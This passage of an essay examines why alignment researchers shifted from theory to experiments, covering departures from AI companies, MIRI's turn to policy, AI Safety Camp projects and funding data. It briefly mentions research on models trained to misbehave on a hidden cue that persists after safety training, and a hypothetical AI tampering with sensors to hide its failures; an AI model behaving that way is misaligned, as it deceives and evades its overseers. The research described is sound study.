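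In *AMA*, answering questions online a few days later, Christiano said he had left largely to do more conceptual and theoretical work, which he had always expected to go back to. He would probably have gone sooner if his colleague Geoffrey Irving hadn't left and put him in charge of the alignment team. Several other people left OpenAI at about the same time, which he said was not a complete coincidence. With many of the colleagues he talked to gone, he had less reason to stay. It also felt like a good time for his team to change managers, though he added that this "might have been a rationalization, hard to say".

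Christiano still believed in experiments. He had stayed at OpenAI largely to start a team that would apply the best available methods to the newest models, and he still encouraged people to join it. He thought that humanity might fail at alignment through sloppy work under time pressure, even if the problem wasn't very hard, and that experienced teams would make this less likely. If the problem did need big new ideas, the same teams would have to test and adopt them.

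He expected more from theory than his colleagues did. He thought there was about a 50% chance of finding a method for aligning powerful AI that looks on paper as if it should work. He said most people he knew doubted this would happen but were happy for him to try. Someone with that estimate has a good reason to look for such a method, whatever the pay.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) currently works on formal explanations of how trained neural networks produce their behaviour. This is theory but not agent foundations, and it accepts the prosaic assumption about what powerful AI will look like. Asked about Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, Christiano said it was probably less good than work he saw as more directly applicable, though not by a huge factor. Counting researchers only as theorists or experimenters would therefore exaggerate how much Christiano had changed his mind.

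Jacob Hilton left OpenAI for ARC in 2023. MATS's page *Jacob Hilton* lists his earlier work as training from human feedback, interpretability and scaling laws, which describe how a model improves as it gets more data and computing power. He told Transformer, in *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, that he had been "relatively well-insulated" from OpenAI's commercial side, so he doesn't seem to have left because the company restricted his research. He suspected that being insulated would be harder now.

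Both men had been theorists before they joined OpenAI. Hilton has a doctorate in set theory, and Christiano has one in statistical learning theory. Their moves resemble those of scientists who went back to their old interests when a themed grant ended. Several years of well-paid experimental work evidently didn't end their interest in theory, but moving back to theory was easier for them than taking it up would be for a software engineer.

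Neither took the risk that an unknown theorist would have taken. By July 2022 ARC had received over $260,000 from Open Philanthropy, according to the EA Forum's *Alignment Research Center*, in addition to its $1.25 million from the FTX Foundation. Hilton kept the OpenAI shares he had already earned. In a post quoted by Fortune (2024), he wrote that he had signed the company's exit agreement "for no other reason than to avoid losing my vested equity".

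### Ngo and Kokotajlo, 2024

Richard Ngo resigned from OpenAI in November 2024 after about three years of work on forecasting and governance. In a public resignation message, he wrote that events at the company over the previous year had left him with unanswered questions and made it harder to trust that his work there would do good in the long run. He also wanted to develop his ideas more openly and with more people. He planned to do independent research on a mix of governance and theoretical alignment, and has since published essays on agents made up of smaller agents.

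Of the people who left OpenAI, Ngo came closest to agent foundations, in a year when most work of that kind fell below Open Philanthropy's funding bar. A researcher looking for the next salary would have chosen evaluations or interpretability. But Ngo had been writing about alignment theory since before he joined OpenAI, so he too was partly returning to an earlier interest.

Daniel Kokotajlo took a larger financial risk. He left OpenAI's governance team in April 2024 because he no longer believed the company would act responsibly as it approached human-level AI. He refused to sign the exit agreement even though he expected to lose shares that *OpenAI Exodus* puts at 85% of his family's net worth. Altman said the following month that OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's shares, so Kokotajlo may not have lost them.

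Kokotajlo told Goldman that he had begun to think about leaving before the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and regretted not going then. Altman's return, and the removal of three board members focused on safety, "sort of sealed the deal". He didn't regret joining, but he complained that OpenAI had betrayed a plan he remembered from 2022, in which AI companies would test their models for long-term risks, commit to limits, and offer the results as a template for laws. In August 2024 he and William Saunders, a former member of the Superalignment team, wrote to the sponsor of a California AI safety bill that OpenAI's objections to it did "not seem in good faith". He also founded the AI Futures Project, which forecasts how AI will develop.

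He therefore stayed in governance but changed who he was doing it for. This roughly fits the evidence account of an employee leaving a well-paid post, except that his evidence was about his employer. His description of those who stayed supports the incentive account. He said that what counts as a reasonable view inside a company depends on what most colleagues think and on their incentives, so it is unsurprising when companies conclude that humanity is best off if they win the race.

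### Departures from Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Irving, whose departure had left Christiano managing a team at OpenAI, moved to Google DeepMind. He left in December 2023 to become a research director at the UK's AI Security Institute, starting in April 2024. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), he recalls thinking that he was giving up technical safety research to advise policymakers, because the research he cared about needed a company's models and computing power. He now calls that view "a bad take". At first he spent about 80% of his advisory time on narrow technical questions, and by the end about 80% on broad ones. He is leaving the institute for family reasons and will start a non-profit to work on several alignment approaches.

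Irving thinks company safety teams use only a narrow range of the available strategies. They naturally do what companies do best, such as training at full scale or examining the internals of the most capable models, and can easily conclude that this is the work that matters. He also blames cultural preferences and "a dose of groupthink". None of these explanations depends on greed. A former OpenAI employee described a related effect, telling Transformer that the company's review of papers by policy, communications and legal staff discouraged people from starting projects they might not be allowed to publish.

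Nicholas Carlini changed employers but kept his topic, adversarial machine learning, which covers ways of attacking and defending AI systems. In *Career Update* (2025), he calls the position he took at the Google Brain laboratory in 2018 a dream job, because he could do open research on the problems he thought most important. He said the most important change since then was Brain's merger into DeepMind, and after seven years he moved to Anthropic to continue the same research. As with Leike, the move is weak evidence about motives, because a rival was willing to pay for the same work.

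Alexander Turner, who had used Long-Term Future Fund grants to study how trained networks come to pursue goals, left Google DeepMind in 2026 over a military contract, not the merits of his research agenda. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, written as TurnTrout, he describes campaigning inside the company for months, first against cloud services for US immigration enforcement and then against a Pentagon deal that didn't rule out autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. His 25-page proposal for contract terms and oversight rules reached senior policy staff, but Google signed the deal on terms he considered weaker than OpenAI's.

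In September 2026 three researchers resigned over the dangers of AI. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before his first shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He said he hadn't seen the company compromise on safety, but he expected competition to make it cut corners. Days later Josh Engels and Bilal Chughtai announced they had left Google DeepMind. Chughtai warned that AI may be advancing faster than alignment research, according to Kanchwala's *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* (2026). Engels, who had been on the company's AGI safety team, warned of "immense harm" within five years, according to Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind researcher quits with grim warning on AI causing 'immense harm'* (2026).

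| Researcher | Left | Main stated reason | What they gave up | Later work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI, 2021 | Wanted to do theory | Leading the alignment team | Toward theory |
| Jacob Hilton | OpenAI, 2023 | No public complaint | Salary, but not his earned shares | Toward theory |
| Geoffrey Irving | Google DeepMind, 2023 | Wanted to advise government | Access to a company's models | Toward policy, then back to alignment |
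| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI, 2024 | Lost trust in the leaders | Salary, and the risk of losing most of his family's wealth | Policy, as before |
| Richard Ngo | OpenAI, 2024 | Doubts about the company; wanted to work openly | Salary | Toward theory, with some policy |
| Nicholas Carlini | Google DeepMind, 2025 | Changes after a merger | A post of seven years | The same |
| Alexander Turner | Google DeepMind, 2026 | A military contract | Salary | Too early to tell |
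| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, 2026 | The race between companies | Shares due in two months | Too early to tell |
| Josh Engels and Bilal Chughtai | Google DeepMind, 2026 | AI's dangers | Salaries | Too early to tell |

### Where the leavers started

Nobody in the table moved from theory to experiments, but such a move was almost impossible. AI companies employ very few agent-foundations theorists, and a researcher who already runs experiments on language models can hardly move further toward prosaic work. Any change of topic had to be toward theory, toward policy or out of the field. A fairer measure is how many of the researchers changed topic at all, but the recent cases are too new to tell.

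Looking only at researchers who leave also exaggerates how many would rather work on something else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company employs 100 alignment researchers, 10 of whom would prefer theory. Over five years, half of those 10 leave, and so do 10% of the other 90. People who prefer theory then make up 5 of the 14 leavers, or 36%, but only 10% of the original staff. An observer who saw only the leavers might conclude that salaries were keeping a third of the researchers away from theory.

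A better comparison is with people who held the same beliefs and stayed. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that when Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger remained at Anthropic. The two had similar views about the danger, and we can't tell from their choices which of them cared more. Someone who thinks the danger is great can reasonably see that as a reason to work on alignment where the models are.

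Hubinger is also a rare example of a move in the other direction. At MIRI, he did conceptual work on how a trained network might come to have goals of its own and hide them. After joining Anthropic around the start of 2023, he led experiments in which language models trained to misbehave on a particular cue kept doing so after safety training. MIRI could have kept paying him, so a loss of funding didn't force him to leave. At Anthropic he could test the same worry, and he was probably paid more as well, so it's unclear how much each attracted him.

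### MIRI's gifts and its new strategy

MIRI, the institute that named agent foundations, changed course as an organisation when its money was unusually secure. In May 2021 an anonymous donor gave it cryptocurrency worth about $15.6 million, its largest gift ever, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave about $4.4 million. The anonymous donor let MIRI spend up to $2.5 million of the larger gift each year until 2024 and the rest after that. MIRI therefore didn't have to show a grantmaker any experimental results.

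For most of the next two years MIRI published little about its plans, and its newsletter stopped after July 2022. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced that its top priority was now "broad public communication and policy change", though it would still support some technical research. MIRI said it had changed priorities because it had become more and more pessimistic that humanity would solve alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to halt the most advanced AI development for long enough to find a safer path.

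MIRI's stated aim was to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide (Duleba, 2024, *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*). It believed that nothing less would stop a future misaligned system from destroying humanity. MIRI also set up a technical governance group, which does the kind of work on verifying agreements that Aaron Scher turned to after his FTX grant.

MIRI changed its agenda without being sure that donors would support the new work. At the end of 2024 it said it still had about two years of reserves, but didn't know how many funders of its 2019 alignment research would also pay for communications and policy. It thought the new strategy might be easier to fund, because the public had become more interested in AI extinction risk and the argument for the strategy was simpler and less technical.

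Switching to outreach also created a skills problem. When MIRI announced the strategy, one person replied that it had probably hired its staff for their technical knowledge and their optimism about solving alignment, and that outreach might need different people. This was less of a problem for MIRI than for most research groups, because it had done public outreach until around 2013, when it gave that up to concentrate on mathematics.

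### Why MIRI did not turn to experiments

MIRI had come to doubt that any research programme, including its own, would solve alignment before companies built AI more capable than people. If it had doubted only its own agenda, prosaic alignment would have been the obvious alternative, because language models had improved greatly, experiments were cheap, and most of the new grants were for work on current models. On MIRI's view, though, switching from theorems to experiments would not help, because experiments would also take too long.

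MIRI also distrusted evidence from experiments on current models. Nate Soares, who ran the organisation at the time, had argued in 2022 that a system's abilities would probably carry over to new situations much better than its good behaviour would. If so, methods that work on today's models would fail at about the point where failure became disastrous. Successful experiments beforehand wouldn't be much comfort, since they would be expected even if Soares were right.

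In his 2021 answers, before ChatGPT was released, Christiano had disagreed with MIRI about how hard the alignment problem was. He thought it might not be extremely hard and that people could still fail by doing a poor job in the last rush, in which case careful teams working on current models would save lives. MIRI believed the problem was extremely hard, so such teams could do little to help. Funding doesn't obviously explain either position. Christiano went from experiments to theory and MIRI went from theory to politics, and both believed that large neural networks were likely to lead to very capable AI.

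MIRI's case fits poorly with a simple version of the evidence account. MIRI seems to have left technical research altogether because the success of language models, which converted many researchers to experiments, suggested that less time was left. New evidence can therefore reduce the number of theorists without producing any new experimenters. The case also fits poorly with the incentive account. MIRI had money and could have proposed experiments to the funders who wanted them, but it chose to campaign against the industry that pays the highest salaries.

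A less flattering explanation is that MIRI had a motive to decide that nobody's research would work in time, because its own had largely failed. It is easier to admit that the problem was too hard for everyone than that others had a better approach. Campaigning also gave MIRI a purpose that its research no longer provided, and its leaders had a long record of warning about extinction. Outsiders cannot rule this explanation out, but MIRI published its disappointment with its own research in 2020, four years before it adopted a new mission, which makes the explanation somewhat less likely.

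For the theorists MIRI employed, the change was closer to a funding shock than a choice, because MIRI's leaders changed their minds and the theorists lost an employer that had paid for agent foundations work for a decade. Their response is therefore separate evidence from MIRI's.

Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers made a smaller change late in 2025, when the company pulled back from some of that work, according to Transformer. The team was disappointed with its attempts to reverse-engineer whole networks and chose to concentrate on problems where it could measure progress on current models. Like MIRI, it had secure funding and poor results, but it responded by moving closer to existing AI, which MIRI did not do. MIRI would explain its own choice by saying that it expected current methods to fail. An incentive theorist would point out that only the DeepMind team worked for a company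 with products to improve.

### Wealth and stated reasons

Many people who publicly resign from AI companies have earned shares worth more than most researchers will make in a career, and some can live without a salary for years. Hilton protected his shares before he moved to a non-profit. Even Coxon, who left Anthropic before receiving any shares there, told Axios that he still had shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. Christiano's return to theory doesn't show that a theorist with no savings could afford to do the same. Wealth also makes giving up money a weaker test of motives than it looks. If someone who already has enough money gives up more of it for a favourite subject, the choice shows that the subject mattered more to them than the extra money, but not how they would have chosen at 25 with debts.

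OpenAI's exit agreement also kept some departing employees from explaining why they left. Willison quotes the Vox reporter Kelsey Piper, who found that its ban on criticism lasted for life and that even acknowledging the agreement broke it. Saunders gave no reason when he resigned in February 2024 and answered "no comment" when asked, so anyone recording reasons for departures in March would have had none to enter for him. Six months after resigning, he co-signed Kokotajlo's letter. The Decoder's *OpenAI's oppressive gag orders silenced ex-employees until now* reports that Hilton left on good terms, which is a little more believable because he didn't add complaints once he was free to speak.

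Shares can also influence what people say after they leave a company. One former employee who replied to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* had sold all his OpenAI shares to avoid a conflict of interest with his new work at METR, the model-testing non-profit. Coxon, by contrast, argued that he could be believed because he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. That is a fair point, but someone who owns part of a competitor isn't financially neutral.

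Most people would also rather attribute a move to principle or curiosity than to boredom, a bad manager or a better offer. Christiano's remark about rationalisation is unusual because he raised the doubt himself. It is even easier to credit other people with better motives. After Turner published his essay, Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left to found a start-up, saying that he and his colleagues wanted the fun and freedom of doing so. Turner acknowledged that no public information connected the departure to the Pentagon deal, but still praised Dean for honouring his 2018 pledge not to support autonomous weapons.

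Records of share sales could provide better evidence than resignation letters. When an AI company lets staff sell shares, some researchers become financially independent on a particular date, for reasons unrelated to the merits of their agendas. If pay had been keeping them on experiments, they should be more likely to turn to theory or leave technical research in the next year or two than researchers hired just too late to sell. Staff know about these sales in advance and some plan around them, so a study would also have to count changes of topic made before the sale. The companies have the sale records, and many of the researchers' papers are public.

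## Did unfunded independents move the same way as funded researchers?

Unfunded independents do alignment research without a grant or research salary, usually in their spare time or while living on savings. If they turned from theory to experiments as fast as funded researchers did, grants and salaries can't fully explain the shift.

Unfunded independents probably moved in the same broad direction as funded researchers. When AI Safety Camp ran short of money and its organisers worked as volunteers, about half of its projects still dealt with current AI models. But nobody has followed a fixed group of unfunded researchers through these years, and the usual counts of papers and people don't record who had funding. Many unfunded people also hoped for a grant or a job, so their choices are weaker evidence of what researchers would work on if funding didn't matter.

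### Papers and grants

A genealogy of AI safety compiled in 2026 lists 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, such as grants, new organisations and influential papers. Foundations and strategy, a category that includes agent foundations, makes up 67% of the events up to 2013 and 6% from 2024 onward, while technical safety work rises to about 60%. These shares are weak evidence that the field abandoned theory, because the first period contains only nine events. The compiler also warns that the totals show how much went into the collection, not how much happened, and recent years got a far more thorough search.

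The genealogy's most surprising result is that attention to interpretability far outran the grants for it. It measures attention by counting preprints that match certain search terms, and compares topics like this:

attention gap = papers on the topic / (average papers per grant dollar across all topics × grant dollars for the topic)

For interpretability the gap is about 37, because the genealogy lists only about $1 million in grants for that topic. Most of the papers' authors probably drew a salary, though, since the $1 million leaves out pay at AI companies and universities, as well as $84 million in grants that couldn't be assigned to a safety topic. The gap would vanish if the true spending were about $38 million. Goodfire, an interpretability company, raised more than that in a single $50 million round, which the genealogy lists separately.

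The paper counts don't show a swing toward interpretability within the field either. Interpretability papers rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025, a factor of 9.5, while safety papers as a whole rose from 351 to 3,813, a factor of about 11. The two counts use different search terms, so this comparison is rough. Preprint counts also leave out many theorists.

### Headcounts by topic

The *shallow reviews* are annual lists of technical safety agendas, with the people and funders behind many of them. They might be a better way to follow independents because they include forum posts as well as papers. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (technicalities, Stag and colleagues, 2024) is the second in the series. Arb Research published the third, but spent only about two hours on each entry.

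The reviews had about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. *Methodology*, the page that explains how the team built the 2025 review, says "We looked harder and the field has grown" and puts the field's growth at around 20% a year. At that rate, 200 links would have grown to fewer than 300 in two years, so most of the increase must come from looking harder. The 2025 team also changed the categories. The main division used to be between controlling models and understanding them, and is now between methods that look inside a model and methods that don't. Comparing links per topic across the three years would mostly measure these editorial changes.

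The reviews don't include funding totals, and they mostly cover work that is ready to become a paper. An unpaid researcher who spends a year on a theorem and gives up would not appear in them.

Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people work full-time on what it calls iterative alignment, which means adjusting a model until its outputs improve, and 10 to 50 on removing dangerous knowledge from models. The first figure is nearly as large as McAleese's count of about 600 people in all of technical AI safety. The estimates conflict because Arb Research includes the companies' post-training teams, who prepare models for release and might not call themselves safety researchers.

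Counts of people doing the most ambitious work depend just as much on definitions. In *PSA*, Nguyen and Barnett (2026) argued that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligent AI. They named as exceptions the Alignment Research Center, a newly announced group called Sequent, parts of Google DeepMind, and some scattered people at universities or on their own. Paul Christiano replied that probably a few hundred people do direct alignment work, because he also counted research on supervising and understanding existing systems. Neither estimate includes how many of these people are unfunded.

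### AI Safety Camp without its money

AI Safety Camp provides the most useful record of what people study without a research salary. It runs online for about three months a year. Research leads propose projects and recruit small teams, whose members often take part alongside a degree or a job.

AI Safety Camp had received money that came from FTX, and after the collapse the camp froze $255,000 in case FTX's administrators demanded it back. When it announced its 2023 edition, it told applicants that it couldn't promise to pay team members because "a confirmed grant fell through" (AI Safety Camp, 2023). That June it froze a year's salary for three staff, according to its later appeal for donations. Two organisers, Linda Linsefors and Remmelt Ellen, ran the 2024 edition as volunteers. AI Safety Camp's *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10* reports that this edition had 159 participants,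 the most of any camp so far, and the fewest staff.

Applications to join a team barely changed, with 229 for 2022, 219 for 2023 and 222 for 2024. The camp still had $99,000 for participants' stipends in 2024, only about $600 each, so people were evidently willing to do this research for very little money.

The table sorts the projects in the 2023 announcement and in the 2024 list, which Pochinkov (2023) summarised in *AISC 2024*. The theory category includes projects on agents in general and on the dynamics of very advanced AI.

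| Type of project | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 3 | 5 |
| Experiments, methods or tools for current models | 6 | 16 |
| Policy, campaigning, literature reviews and other | 5 | 8 |
| Total | 14 | 29 |

Work on current models went from 43% of projects to 55%. With so few projects, the standard error of that change is about 16 points, so it could easily be due to chance. If we count only theory and work on current models, theory's share was 33% in 2023 and 24% in 2024. Among the Long-Term Future Fund's grants for technical research, theory's share on the same basis was 30% for most of 2022 and 41% for the following six months. The unpaid projects therefore don't appear to have been more theoretical than the paid ones, though the numbers are small.

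The projects reflect the organisers' choices as well as what unpaid people wanted to study. The organisers turned down about a fifth of the ordinary proposals for 2024 and deliberately looked for a wide range of approaches. Linsefors studies agent foundations herself. The camp may therefore have had more theory than a random group of volunteers would have chosen.

The loss of funding was also only partly an outside shock. The person who had assessed the camp for two other funders told the organisers that he wasn't very interested in most of the projects they had found. *Why AI Safety Camp struggles with fundraising (FBB #2)* discusses objections to the people running the camp as well as to the projects. The camp was short of money partly because funders disliked its choices, so its mix of topics may be as much evidence about those funders as about unpaid researchers.

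### Research leads who came back

Besides the two organisers, at least eight people led projects in more than one year between the 2023 and 2025 camps, so their topics can be compared directly. The 2025 projects come from the list that AI Safety Camp (2024) published when applications opened.

| Research lead | Earlier project | Later project | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Ivanitskiy | How transformers, the networks behind language models, search for solutions | The same | None |
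| Alice Rigg | Interpretability | Networks that are easier to interpret | Small |
| Domenic Rosati | Models that resist harmful editing | Models that resist learning harmful behaviour | Small |
| Nell Watson | Fitting models to individual users' values | Guiding models with extra information | Small |
| Bogdan-Ionut Cirstea | Giving language models human-like moral biases | Review of plans to automate alignment research | Moderate |
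| Paul Bricman | A language model for debate | Debate, plus detecting agents in raw data | Added some agent foundations |
| Johannes Mayer | Designing the algorithms of intelligence directly | The same | None |
| Sahil | Theory of mind-like systems | AI interfaces for conceptual research | Partly toward building tools |

Nobody clearly dropped theory for experiments on models. Mayer kept a theoretical agenda for two years, and Sahil's later project still aimed to help conceptual researchers. Bricman moved slightly in the opposite direction. If the group became more prosaic, that was mostly because new people arrived with prosaic projects.

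These eight include only leads who came back, which excludes anyone who lost interest in theory and left the field, or who took a full-time job at an AI company. It is also unclear how each of the eight made a living, so some may have had grants.

### Sparse autoencoders in 2023

The best-known case of independents keeping pace with a company comes from interpretability. A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to say what the neuron does. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, simpler network that learns to describe the model's internal activity as a mixture of many features, with only a few active at a time. Its training minimises roughly this quantity:

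loss = error in reconstructing the activity + λ × total strength of the active features

A larger λ makes the autoencoder use fewer features at once, which tends to make each one easier to interpret but worsens the reconstruction.

In September 2023 Hoagy Cunningham, Logan Smith and others published a paper showing that sparse autoencoders find highly interpretable features in language models. Anthropic published very similar work the next month. Two groups with different employers and very different resources had arrived at the same method at almost the same time.

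But these independents had funding. Zhang and colleagues report that the Long-Term Future Fund had supported Smith for two years at $40,000 every six months and had paid Cunningham for the same work. The comparison is therefore between researchers on grants and researchers on salaries. It shows that researchers didn't need a company job to arrive at this topic, but not that they would have done so without any money.

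The grant doesn't seem to have determined Smith's topic, though. The fund described the grant as support for building language-model tools to help alignment researchers, but he produced the autoencoder work. His interest in interpretability also lasted through several years and more than one source of support. Before the FTX collapse, he was listed on an AI Safety Camp team studying whether more modular neural networks would be easier to interpret.

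The fund also gave Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid $40,000 to rewrite their work on steering language models for an academic audience, after they had posted the main results on LessWrong. Someone who knew only the grant's date and subject might think it had drawn them to the topic.

People disagree about how much the independents contributed. Linchuan Zhang, who manages grants at the fund, thought the work on sparse autoencoders by Anthropic and independents was among the most meaningful progress in AI safety and interpretability that year. A senior researcher who read a draft objected that only Anthropic's evidence was strong enough to be worth building on. Zhang found this plausible but not overwhelmingly convincing, and said he lacked the expertise to judge. If the objection is right, Anthropic's resources mattered more for how convincing the results were than for the choice of topic.

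Zhang believes Anthropic later hired some of the independents whom the fund had paid to work on autoencoders. They got those jobs by working on the same thing as the company, and other independents could see that.

### Unpaid but hoping

If unfunded researchers moved the same way as funded ones, that supports the evidence account only if the unfunded had nothing to gain by moving, and most of them did. AI Safety Camp calls itself partly a "talent funnel", and in its appeal for the 2026 edition it counts 43 AI safety jobs that former participants took and 10 organisations they founded. The appeal also quotes someone saying that projects are easier to fund once they have some initial results.

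At one point Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, employed six former participants, including both of its co-founders. One of them said that the sixth camp got him into the field, that his research there still influenced Apollo, and that his team's first follow-up grant was about $125,000. Anyone choosing a camp project could see that interpretability had led to grants and jobs for others.

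Unpaid programmes can also steer people. AI Safety Hub (2023) ran a summer research programme that was unpaid because it lacked funds. It told participants to aim for a preprint in the style of a machine-learning conference or workshop paper, and three groups soon had papers accepted at workshops. A volunteer with twelve weeks and that goal has a clear reason to run an experiment instead of starting theoretical work.

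Rejected applicants are another problem. If they drifted toward the topics they applied for, as rejected applicants in Sweden seem to have done, they make a poor stand-in for people whom money never influenced. In the eleven months to March 2024, the Long-Term Future Fund turned down 666 of 825 applications. Those rejections outnumber the people McAleese estimates were working full-time in technical AI safety, although some applications were for other subjects and some people may have applied more than once.

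Invented numbers show how large the resulting mistake could be. Suppose that over four years new evidence moves everyone 10 points toward prosaic work, the hope of a grant or job moves anyone who wants one by another 15, and actually receiving money adds 5:

- funded researchers move 10 + 15 + 5 = 30 points
- rejected applicants move 10 + 15 = 25 points
- people who never wanted money for it move 10 points

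Someone who compared only the first two groups would correctly find that receiving money added 5 points, but might then attribute the other 25 to the evidence, which accounted for only 10.

Departures also distort the comparison. Smith and the Apollo researchers, who had been studying interpretability, left the unfunded pool when they won grants or got jobs, while some theorists gave up and went back to ordinary work. Nobody has counted either kind of departure, so it's unclear which way the survivor effect biases the comparison.

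### People who stayed in theory

Some researchers kept working on agent foundations while the field turned to language models. Alex Altair, who thinks today's models can't yet show what he wants to understand, led a 2024 camp project on whether any system that reliably achieves goals must contain something like a plan and a model of the world. Matthias Mayer's 2025 project developed a mathematical framework for working out cause and effect, based on Scott Garrabrant's work.

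Abram Demski, who co-wrote the essay *Embedded Agency* at MIRI, kept to the institute's agenda after it gave up on technical research as its main mission in 2024. In 2025 he led a camp project on *tiling agents*, the study of when an agent that can modify itself or build a successor will preserve properties such as being safe. This is close to one of the problems on MIRI's 2014 list. MIRI had paid for his earlier work on the agenda, but it is unclear who was paying him by 2025.

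Theorists who stay are not necessarily ignoring the evidence. One reader of *PSA* accepted that theory without experiments has a poor track record, but argued that testing alignment on a superintelligent system would require building one, which would kill everyone. The reader therefore preferred an approach that probably won't work to one that would certainly go wrong. Neither better language models nor a grant would change that argument. The evidence account allows for such people, provided they really hold this view and aren't just reluctant to leave a subject they have put years into.

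If unfunded theorists mostly stayed while funded theorists mostly switched, money probably caused much of the shift. The public records include several theorists who stayed but no list of everyone who had the same agenda in 2022, so we can't calculate what share stayed.

### Do people choose the easier problems?

John Wentworth's explanation in *The Field of AI Alignment* of why researchers move to easier problems doesn't depend on pay, although grants can reinforce the move. He describes an imaginary newcomer, Carol, who starts working on how to get a model to report what it knows. She notices that a capable system might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. Nobody would then see the failure, so the usual method of trying something, watching it fail and fixing it wouldn't work. She can't see how to begin and goes back to an easier problem.

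Wentworth's researcher justifies working on an easier version of the problem after she has chosen it. She might say that it is still marginal progress, or that near-term AI will solve the hard part. Most often, Wentworth says, she doesn't think about it, because the people around her treat her work as useful. An unpaid researcher also has friends and colleagues, and would be influenced by them in the same way.

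Wentworth blames recruitment for much of this. He says most newcomers arrive through university clubs for effective altruism, and that making headway on the core problems takes about as much technical skill as a physics postdoc. He doesn't think a doctorate is necessary, since he has only an undergraduate degree himself. He wants to recruit physicists and give them a community largely separate from the rest of the field. At ILIAD, an alignment conference devoted to theory, he met people who had ideas for solving the hard problems and were making progress.

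If Wentworth is right, unfunded people should move toward prosaic work about as fast as funded ones, because both groups include the same kind of newcomer. The evidence account also predicts similar rates. Unlike the evidence account, Wentworth's predicts that people with strong technical training should be more likely to stay with the hard problems, whether or not anyone pays them.

Wentworth's critics dispute that the pattern is a fault. The interpretability researcher Leo Gao pointed out that most work in many fields is poor, partly because of bad incentives, while a few people do good work anyway. If so, Wentworth is holding alignment to an unusually high standard. A later reviewer liked much of the essay but thought that researchers with well-developed taste can do great alignment work by following their curiosity, without setting out to solve the whole problem.

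### Do experiments become more relevant as AI improves?

Christiano gave a different reason in his 2026 replies. He wrote that incremental work on present and near-future models looks "more and more exciting over time as AI improves" because the problems in real systems are getting closer to the long-run problems people worry about. A method for supervising a chatbot in 2020 had little to do with superintelligence, but a method for supervising an AI that does research is more relevant to it.

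Christiano was answering a reader who thought theoretical alignment was in a slump because companies had built capable AI by trial and error, without a theory of intelligence. He replied that many theorists had long believed language models might scale to very capable AI, and quoted his own essay from ten years earlier. He said the methods ARC is developing are meant for language models. So in his view, the success of these models is a reason to do more experiments but doesn't make all theory obsolete.

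Christiano does not think the present balance is right either. He wrote that machine-learning researchers, policymakers and effective altruists predictably undervalue foundational work, and that there is "a real chance" other methods will break down when AI improves very quickly. His explanation for the growth of incremental work could be right even if the field has gone too far in that direction.

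Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* had earlier argued for experiments. One reader objected that it made theorists sound more foolish than they were, because some had hoped to design new algorithms that were easier to align.

Another participant in the 2026 discussion made the main argument against Christiano, which is that someone trying to align today's models will be drawn to methods that work only because the models are weak, since those offer the easiest gains. The same person noted that researchers inside companies probably know things outsiders don't, but also have stronger incentives to think the incremental approach will work. This suggests looking at outsiders with no prospect of a company job. Christiano's explanation would be more convincing if they too came to find experiments more relevant as models improved.

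### Do companies' interests favour interpretability?

A third explanation is that alignment research drifts toward whatever helps AI companies. One critic compares interpretability to the space race, in which scientists who wanted to explore space also helped develop missile technology. Understanding a network's internals can help a company make it more efficient. The critic's example is Hyena, whose developers used interpretability tests to guide their choices as they designed an alternative to part of the standard language model that needs less computation. The critic also thinks newcomers copy people who look wealthy and confident and belong to a growing group, so companies can influence the choices of people they will never hire.

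This would explain the high number of interpretability papers per grant dollar, since company salaries don't appear in the grant totals. If it is right, unfunded people should also follow the companies.

Events since 2023 fit it less well, because Google DeepMind scaled back some of its interpretability work in 2025. Companies also have a commercial reason to make models follow instructions, and Arb Research's headcounts suggest that far more of their staff work on that than on interpretability. The critic accepts that interpretability could plausibly help with AI systems slightly more capable than people, but thinks it gets far more effort than that justifies.

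### A study of the same people

A study could separate some of these explanations by following a fixed group of named people who were working on alignment before FTX failed in November 2022, including any who later left. *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research* provides a public dataset of alignment writing from forums and preprints, collected in 2022. Researchers could start with everyone who has at least two technical pieces in it, then add participants in earlier AI Safety Camps, many of whom had published nothing.

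Two readers would then classify what each person produced in every half-year from 2021 to 2025 as agent foundations, other theory, experiments on models, or something else. They should not see names or funders, and the categories should stay the same throughout, unlike those in the shallow reviews. They should classify the finished work, not the grant description, because Smith's grant would otherwise count as tool-building. For 300 people, each reader would make 3,000 judgements. At two minutes a judgement, the pair would need about 200 hours in total.

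Ideally, the 300 people would include 100 researchers who had funding throughout, 100 applicants whom funders turned down, and 100 people who never tried to get paid for alignment research. The explanations make different predictions for these groups.

| Explanation | Funded throughout | Rejected applicants | Never sought pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence about AI | Move toward experiments | Move about as much | Move about as much |
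| Receiving money | Move toward experiments | Move little | Move little |
| Hope of a grant or job | Move toward experiments | Move about as much | Move little |
| Preference for easier problems | Move toward experiments | Move about as much | Move about as much |
| Cheaper experiments | Move a little | Move more | Move more |

With 100 people in each group, the study could reliably detect a difference of about 20 percentage points, such as 50% of one group switching and 30% of another, but not a smaller one. People who left the field would count as a separate outcome, and the study team could ask some of them what they would have worked on.

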